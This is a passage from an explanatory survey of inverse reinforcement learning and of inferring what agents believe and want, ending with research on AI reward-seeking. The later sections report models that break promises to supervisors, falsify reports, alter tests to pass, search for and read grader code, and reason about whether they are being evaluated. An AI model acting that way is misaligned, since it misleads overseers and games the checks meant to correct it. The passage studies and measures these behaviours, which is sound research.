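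Let $x$ be the path that a person demonstrates, $\Phi(x)$ a list of its features, such as how close it comes to a laptop, and $\theta$ the weights that the person gives them. The robot assumes that

$$P(x \mid \theta,\beta) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x))}{\sum_{x'}\exp(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x'))}$$

where $\beta$ is apparent rationality, or $1/\sigma$ in the earlier notation. A $\beta$ of zero means that the person picks paths at random. The robot considers only weights $\theta$ of a fixed overall length, because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would otherwise make no difference. It starts with equal probabilities for many combinations of $\theta$ and $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule. If the most probable $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, it can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration.

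In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high $\beta$ from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, $\beta$ was low for every set of weights.

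The warning failed when a feature missing from the robot's model was correlated with one the model included. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that those people cared about the laptop. There was also a false alarm when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately, so individual demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot's model included the relevant feature. Combining all twelve demonstrations mostly solved that problem.

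A second version of the method handles people who push the arm to correct it while it is moving. The robot compares the push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. If the person has pushed much harder than the known features required, $\hat\beta$ is low. The person was probably trying to change something else, so the robot adjusts its weights less.

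In a study with twelve participants, the robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each kind of mistake, the robot's model included the feature that people had to correct in one task and omitted it in the other. When the feature was missing, the method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour than treating every push as informative did. When the feature was included, the two approaches did not differ significantly. The method reduces false conclusions about the features in the robot's model, but it can't add a missing feature.

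Apparent rationality can't reveal a wrong model that fits well. People who wrongly think the café is open set out 73 per cent of the time, just as people who want a walk do, so their $\beta$ would look normal. Low apparent rationality doesn't show which assumption is wrong either. Alice, who put off her task for eight days, looked very noisy to an observer who ignored hyperbolic discounting, even though the observer assumed the right kind of goal.

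### Planning for worst-case dynamics

An observer who suspects that the assumed dynamics are wrong can look for a policy that does reasonably well even if they are. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that must imitate an expert who acted in a different environment, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving a car that handles differently. The learner knows how often the expert visited each state, but not the expert's dynamics.

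Suppose that "go" takes the expert to a good place, with a reward of 1 in every later period, 90 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent of the time the expert slips into a bad place, with a reward of −1 per period. "Stop" always leads to the bad place. The expert sensibly chooses "go". The learner never slips, but maximum causal entropy IRL makes it match how often the expert ends up in each place, so it has to choose "stop" 10 per cent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected total reward is 7.2, whereas always choosing "go" would give it 9.

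Viano and colleagues train the learner against an imaginary opponent, who takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and chooses the worst available action. If $1-\alpha$ is 0.1, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad place, and the learner can match the record while always choosing "go" itself. Once the opponent is removed, the learner gets the full 9. The algorithm alternates between finding the learner's best policy against this opponent under the current rewards and adjusting the rewards to bring the pair's visits closer to the expert's.

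Tests in five grid worlds compared the standard method with the robust one. The expert's moves went to a random cell up to 20 per cent of the time, and the learner's up to 10 per cent. The standard method did worse as the two environments grew further apart, while the robust method performed close to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it allowed for errors that weren't there.

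The main comparisons used the best-performing of four values of $\alpha$, which a real observer couldn't pick out without knowing the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting $1-\alpha$ from a rough estimate of how far the two sets of dynamics differ. If $1-\alpha$ is too low, performance declines much as it does with the standard method, but if it is too high, performance drops only slightly. Their general guarantee is weaker for the robust method than for the standard one, except when no policy can match the expert's visits. The experts in the experiments also understood their own environments, so the results don't show what happens when an expert has false beliefs.

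### Keeping every reward that fits

Another response is to keep all the reward functions that fit instead of choosing one immediately. Earlier work on such "feasible reward sets" mostly assumed an optimal demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replaced this assumption with a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes. If $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, a reward function $r$ is feasible when

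$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every demonstrator } k$$

The first term is the most reward any policy could collect under $r$, the second is what the demonstrator collects, and $\epsilon_k$ is the limit the observer has set. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it, because a reward function has to satisfy every limit.

Suppose two people walk home along a road with two shortcuts, each worth 1 to anyone who takes it. Ana knows only the first shortcut and Ben only the second, so each misses a reward of 1. If the observer pools their walks, half of them use each shortcut, and maximum entropy IRL assigns both shortcuts a value of 0. The feasible set contains many pairs of values, with neither value above 1. To choose among them, Kim and colleagues take the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline.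 If the baseline is someone who takes neither shortcut, this method gives each shortcut a value of 1. The best walk under that reward function uses both shortcuts, which neither Ana nor Ben has done.

Kim and colleagues' main experiment resembled this. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew where one portal led and otherwise planned as if there were none. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred rewards. Their method reduced the shortfall from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while the shortfall for maximum entropy IRL hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550.

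In another experiment, a small language model was trained on arithmetic problems that required five software tools, learning from demonstrators who each knew one tool. The trained model ranked the correct sequence of steps above a slightly faulty one in 64 per cent of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

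The observer needs only an upper limit on the reward each demonstrator loses through mistakes, not knowledge of what each one believes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the observer may not have these limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward function without the observer noticing, because the set of possible reward functions never becomes empty. It always includes a reward that is the same everywhere, under which every demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. The method also assumes that the demonstrators want the same thing. If Ana knew about Ben's shortcut and disliked it, the observer would still recommend it to her.

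### Predictions that don't depend on the choice of reward

Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used their simulated firm to show which ones. The table gives the firm's percentage chance of entering the market when demand is low.

| Change | True firm | Inferred firm, assuming worthless equipment | Inferred firm, assuming no fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
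| None | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| A subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Entry cost falls by 10 per cent | 80.3 | 72.5 | 99.8 |
| High, medium and low demand become equally likely each period | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Entry cost changes to that of a more profitable market | 91.4 | 81.7 | 100.0 |

The true firm has an entry cost of 9, so the subsidy and the 10 per cent cut have the same effect on it. An observer who has inferred an entry cost of −0.5 would apply the cut to that figure, raising it to −0.45, and would wrongly predict that the cut makes entry slightly less attractive.

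Potential shaping explains the difference. In the earlier example, an extra reward of 4.5 for going to a railway station cancelled a penalty of 5 one step later. A known bonus for some action does not change either amount, so they still cancel. A 10 per cent cut in all rewards at the station reduces the penalty to 4.5, which is worth 4.05 one step earlier, so going to the station now appears to bring a gain of 0.45. If the agent's real rewards at the station are zero, the cut does not change them.

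The same applies to Harold Zurcher's engines. Rust assumed that replacing an engine cost the same at any mileage. Without that assumption, an observer can still predict from Zurcher's choices how he would respond to a fixed surcharge on every replacement, provided the observer can express the surcharge in units of $\sigma$, but not how he would respond to a 10 per cent rise in the cost.

Removing an option is also safe. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if a hospital takes one treatment off a doctor's list, all compatible reward functions predict the same choices among the remaining treatments and the same change in the doctor's total reward. Their paper also provides confidence intervals for such estimates. If every reward doubled, however, all compatible reward functions would predict the same new behaviour but could give different figures for how much the agent had gained.

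Changes to the dynamics or the discount factor generally produce different predictions. The change in demand in the table is an exception because the researchers knew the firm's operating profit at each level of demand, so only the entry cost, fixed cost and equipment value were in doubt. In the farmland study, the original model and the one that used land prices gave the same prediction of how planting would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted effects in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

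When the predictions differ, an observer can report their range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues developed ways to calculate this range. Mild assumptions about the rewards can narrow it.

All these results assume that the agent's beliefs are known. In the retirement example, one economist inferred that women thought working would raise their chance of a high income by 0.55, while the other assumed 0.2. Both could explain why half of the women on a low income worked. If the government offered a bonus worth 1 for working this year, both economists would expect 73 per cent to work. If it instead promised the same bonus next year to everyone who then had a high income, the first would expect 63 per cent to work this year and the second 55 per cent.

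## Inferring what AI systems believe and want

The woman nearing retirement makes each year's decision only once. With an AI system, a researcher can run a thousand copies from the same starting point and change one detail each time. This nearly eliminates sampling error and allows experiments that nobody could arrange for a person. But all the copies share the same goals and beliefs, so running them in one situation doesn't help separate the effects of goals from those of beliefs. To do that, the researcher has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

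### Recovering beliefs from choices between goals

Many AI systems pursue whatever goal they are given. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to work out what an agent has learned about its environment. Like inverse soft Q-learning, the procedure infers the dynamics from the agent's behaviour and its already known goals.

Suppose a robot can throw a ball at a basket, and a researcher wants to know how likely the robot thinks a throw is to go in. The researcher asks it to press one of two buttons and then make ten throws. If it presses the red button, it succeeds when at most $r$ throws go in, and if it presses the blue button, it succeeds when more than $r$ go in. The button it presses shows which result it thinks is more likely.

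The researcher repeats this with a fresh copy for each $r$ from 0 to 10. A robot that thinks the chance is 0.7 presses blue when $r$ is 6 or less, because it gives "more than 6" a probability of 0.65. At 7 it switches to red, so the researcher can infer that the robot's probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 throws, the range would be about 0.01 wide. Doing the same for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities without looking inside the robot.

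The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume only that its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, for goals made up of at most $n$ sub-goals in sequence. If the true probability of a transition is $p$, the procedure's estimate then satisfies

$$|p_{\text{est}} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the true probability $p$ is 0.7, an agent that does 90 per cent as well as possible on goals with 100 sub-goals gives an estimate within 0.07 of $p$. An agent that does only 10 per cent as well as possible gives the same accuracy if its goals have 892 sub-goals, so even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must have learned a good deal about its environment. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $p$ is 0.001, the first agent's estimate can be off by 0.005, which is five times $p$.

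Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know only whether an overarm or underarm throw is more likely to go in, so it would choose the same throw whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01.

The theorem concerns the real probabilities, since an agent can't do well at these goals without them. Richens and colleagues show that if we instead assume the agent does well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers its internal dynamics. A robot that believes each throw has a 0.7 chance of going in, when only half do, will still switch at 7, and the researcher can compare the inferred belief with the real success rate.

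This method resembles the tickets that pay out if it rains, except that the researcher sets the agent's goal. It fails if the agent is also pursuing something else. For example, if a robot liked red buttons, the researcher would mistake that preference for a belief that it throws badly.

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on records of random movement through it. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the formula. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, but the estimates were still accurate as long as the agent did well on average. The world was tiny and the agents could see all of it. Richens and colleagues say that larger environments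 will need more scalable algorithms.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below a half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to pick a button would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. A robot that thinks its chance of success is 0.7 would choose to aim for three successes in a row (0.34) over one miss (0.30), but one miss over four successes in a row (0.24). Those two choices show that its estimate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

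The theorem also holds when the agent can't see the state it is in. This seems odd, because it means that even an agent that sees nothing must have the right probabilities. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can move at random after pressing a button, so the button is its only real decision, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. If the goals were about the agent's observations instead of the actual state, an agent that sees nothing could do perfectly well without knowing anything about its surroundings.

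### What behaviour in a familiar environment leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new environment. They assume that the system picks whatever it expects to work best and that the observer can see how well each decision worked. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment are correct.

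In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have good blood pressure. A works for all of these patients, and B works for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. Doctors then begin giving every patient a second drug that ensures good blood pressure.

What the AI will now choose depends on what it expects for the 60 per cent whose blood pressure the drug has changed. Good blood pressure may be what makes a treatment work, or some unrecorded trait, such as fitness, may affect both. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit the old records equally well and lead to opposite choices:

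| | Patients whose blood pressure was already good | The rest, under the first set of beliefs | The rest, under the second set | All patients, first set | All patients, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works for | All | Two thirds | None | 80% | 40% |
| B works for | Half | None | All | 20% | 80% |

The observer can still work out limits on the AI's beliefs. Whatever the AI believes about the 60 per cent, it must think that A will work for at least 40 per cent of all patients and B for at most 80 per cent. It could therefore think A worse than B by up to 40 percentage points, so the observer can't be sure that it will choose A. If 90 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure, the limits would be at least 90 per cent for A and at most 55 per cent for B, and the observer could predict that the AI would choose A.

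Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but the observer has no idea what the change is. They also consider an AI that pursues its own measure of health instead of the one on record. If its measure is positive in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the recorded one is positive, the AI could think A worse than B by up to 64 points, rather than 40. With no known link between the two measures, the observer can't narrow the range at all.

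Even in the familiar environment, an AI's behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. For example, an observer might want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group, which is one definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's behaviour can never rule out that it believes this, and can never show that its belief is even close to this.

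Three researchers worked on both papers, and the results are compatible. Bellot and colleagues assume the observer already knows what the agent believes about the effects of its actions in a familiar environment, which is what the button procedure is designed to find. The procedure could recover how often the medical AI expects A to work for patients with good blood pressure, but the two sets of beliefs in the table agree on that and differ on what happens when someone else changes a patient's blood pressure. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

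If prescribing the second drug were one of the AI's own actions, its effects would be among the transition probabilities, and the procedure could recover them. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues find that their limits narrow if the AI is grounded in several environments and the observer has records from all of them.

### Reward functions for language models

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models, mostly to recover the reward function that developers used in training. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested IRL on models whose reward function they knew. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward function and trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward function by comparing non-toxic text, which stood in for the trained model's output, with toxic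 text, which stood in for the output of the model before training.

The reward function is a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses internally to represent a piece of text. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the non-toxic text scores higher than the toxic text by a clear margin, with a heavier penalty when the toxic text in a pair scores higher.

The recovered reward functions distinguished toxic from non-toxic text in sentences not given to the algorithm, with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues then used these reward functions to retrain the models from the start. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent with the recovered reward function and to 6.7 per cent with the original one. The larger model's fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.3 per cent with the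 recovered function and to 22.2 per cent with the original.

The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had hardly changed it. The algorithm also had strong help, because its examples were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. An auditor who doesn't know what a model was trained to do would not have those labels. Eight reward functions inferred from the smaller model had similar accuracy, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But it also means an auditor can't tell from accuracy alone which reward function the model is really pursuing, which is the problem of non-identifiability.

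Later work from the same group tries to measure that problem. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. They compare pairs of texts that the trained and untrained models wrote for the same prompt, and apply the softmax rule with the trained model's text as the preferred option. They add the data in rounds and check that the distribution narrows each time. If it widens, the new data may conflict with the old, or the assumed model may be wrong. They also insert irrelevant keywords into prompts, which should increase the uncertainty of a sound reward function but not of one that relies on a shortcut. In their final check, training with the inferred reward function reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true one.

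A narrowing distribution is not evidence that the assumptions are right, because the observer who wrongly assumed that people knew the café was closed also grew more certain with every departure.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on the pairs that the inferred reward function gets wrong or scores almost equally, since these are the most informative. They report better results than standard IRL on the same kind of toxicity task. *IR$^3$* (2026) addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. It searches the recovered reward function for the features responsible, so that developers can repair them.

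These methods barely account for the model's beliefs. In Bou and colleagues' version, for example, the reward depends only on the text the model writes. Suppose one model avoids insults because it was shaped to dislike them, and another because it expects a grader to penalise them. Both would write the same text, so the method would infer the same reward function for each, but the second model might start insulting people if it came to believe that graders no longer penalised insults.

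### Teaching a model what its grader rewards

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines that difference. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model that tries to get a high score and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed.

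They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, and trained models on them. One set described what OpenAI's grader rewards. Another described what users want, what OpenAI's leadership wants or, as a control, what European Union law requires. There were about 4,600 documents for each authority and preference. None described how an AI system responds, because the model might then simply copy that behaviour.

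Most of the preferences concerned matters of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes. The researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and the other learned the reverse. Both then did ordinary programming tasks. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy used double quotes and $R_2$ is how often the second did, the score is the difference in log-odds:

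$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive score means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the users.

An earlier version failed because it taught models about only one authority at a time. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Teaching the model that two authorities disagree blocks this inference.

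To check the revised method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it still identified the right authority for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also acknowledge that the brief training may have produced only surface habits, which would make this check easier than a real case.

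They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run trained only capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the score in favour of the grader rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Scores for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. But on two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

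In one task about honesty, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish the job without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

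A second test, which tempted models to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For the second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned how these models cheated, so the result suggests that the models had learned something more general than a few specific ways to cheat.

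A model might want the grader's approval either for its own sake or to avoid being changed by further training. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these two motives.

### When the taught belief is only half held

This depends on the models accepting the documents and remembering them at the right moment. Suppose a model follows the grader's preferred style 88 per cent of the time when it remembers the documents, and otherwise picks either style equally often. If it always remembers, its score is 4.0. If it remembers only half the time, it follows the grader 69 per cent of the time and its score drops to 1.6. A model that always remembers but cares less about the grader could also score 1.6. As with the umbrella, we can infer only a combination of the strength of the belief and the strength of the goal from the behaviour.

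This problem also arises in practice. The models could usually repeat what the documents said when asked directly, but often failed to mention it while working. Højmark and colleagues changed their training method to improve recall, but it remained low on some tasks. They acknowledge that a score near zero on a new model might mean that the model doesn't care about the grader or that the training failed to teach it the facts.

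A high score is better evidence, because the two copies differ only in which authority holds which preference, and a belief that didn't affect the model's behaviour couldn't produce a large difference between them. The rise over o3's training is harder to interpret. Later checkpoints might learn better from documents, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

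The researchers also point to the small changes in the pairs without the grader. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with no strong preference between users and the leadership would score near zero however well it remembered the documents. Months of being graded could also make facts about graders in particular easier to recall. This would still count as reward-seeking under the researchers' definition, which concerns how much a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour. But the training would have changed what the model thinks about, as well as or instead of what it wants.

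Training on the documents also changes the model, but the conclusions are about the model as it was before this training. In the honesty test, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they contained so much discussion of honesty. The researchers did not broadly compare the models before and after training to look for other side effects.

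### Models that may think they are being tested

Suppose breaking a promise is worth 2 to a model when it is not being tested and −2 when it is. If the model thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that it is being tested, breaking the promise is worth −1 on average, and with $\sigma = 1$ it does so 27 per cent of the time. For a second model, breaking a promise is worth −1 whether or not it is being tested, and it also breaks promises 27 per cent of the time. In everyday use, the first model thinks the chance of a test is only 10 per cent and breaks its promises 83 per cent of the time, while the second still breaks them 27 per cent of the time.

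The researcher could tell the models that this is not a test, but they may not believe it. If the first model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested falls only from 75 to 65 per cent, it breaks the promise 35 per cent of the time, and a researcher who assumed it believed the statement would conclude that it was fairly trustworthy. Designed situations can make the problem worse, because a request to get more than six balls out of ten into a basket sounds like a test.

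Højmark and colleagues gave models prompts that described a conflict between users and a grader. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only this second model's code would think it cared about users, when it was trying to please a grader.

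This is one reason the researchers taught the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. They suggest doing the same for other traits that are hard to measure when a model suspects it is being tested. They found no clear case of a model doubting what the documents had taught it, but warn that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences.

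The approach also doesn't stop a model from reasoning about which test it is in. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, the late o3 checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It considers whether it is in an evaluation of honesty, concludes that it can't be because the grader runs tests on the code, and breaks its promise. It might have kept the promise if it had guessed differently about the grader.

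### Stated reasoning and internal measurements

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an observer can read this transcript for beliefs and goals that the action alone doesn't show. Højmark and colleagues discovered from such reasoning why their first method had failed.

But the models' stated reasoning is incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. The researchers also found that even when a model does discuss the grader, its reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to its next action. They therefore treat stated reasoning as evidence of reward-seeking, but not as a reliable way to measure it.

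Some actions reveal what a model believes or wants without any explanation. The o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its code in up to a third of runs on these tests. This at least shows that the model thinks there is a grader and wants to know how it works, though it might read the code just to find out what the task requires.

Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's reports on its own models. While Claude Opus 4.8 was in training, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. No one can check these findings against what the model wrote, so their reliability depends on how accurate the monitor is in other cases.

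Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This indicates that the activity influences what the model does, which a correlation alone would not show. However, suppressing it may have disrupted something else the model needed for the task.

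Measuring a model's internal activity can reveal knowledge that its choices don't. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, in which case their procedure could underestimate what it knows. Researchers usually make internal measurements by training a separate program, called a probe, to read a given fact from the model's activity. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the knowledge is in the model or in the probe.

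Models with taught beliefs can be used to test a probe that is supposed to detect what a model believes about its grader, because the experimenter knows what the training documents said. According to earlier work cited by Højmark and colleagues, taught claims produce internal activity much like that of real facts. The probe should therefore give opposite readings for two copies of a model that have learned opposite things about the grader.
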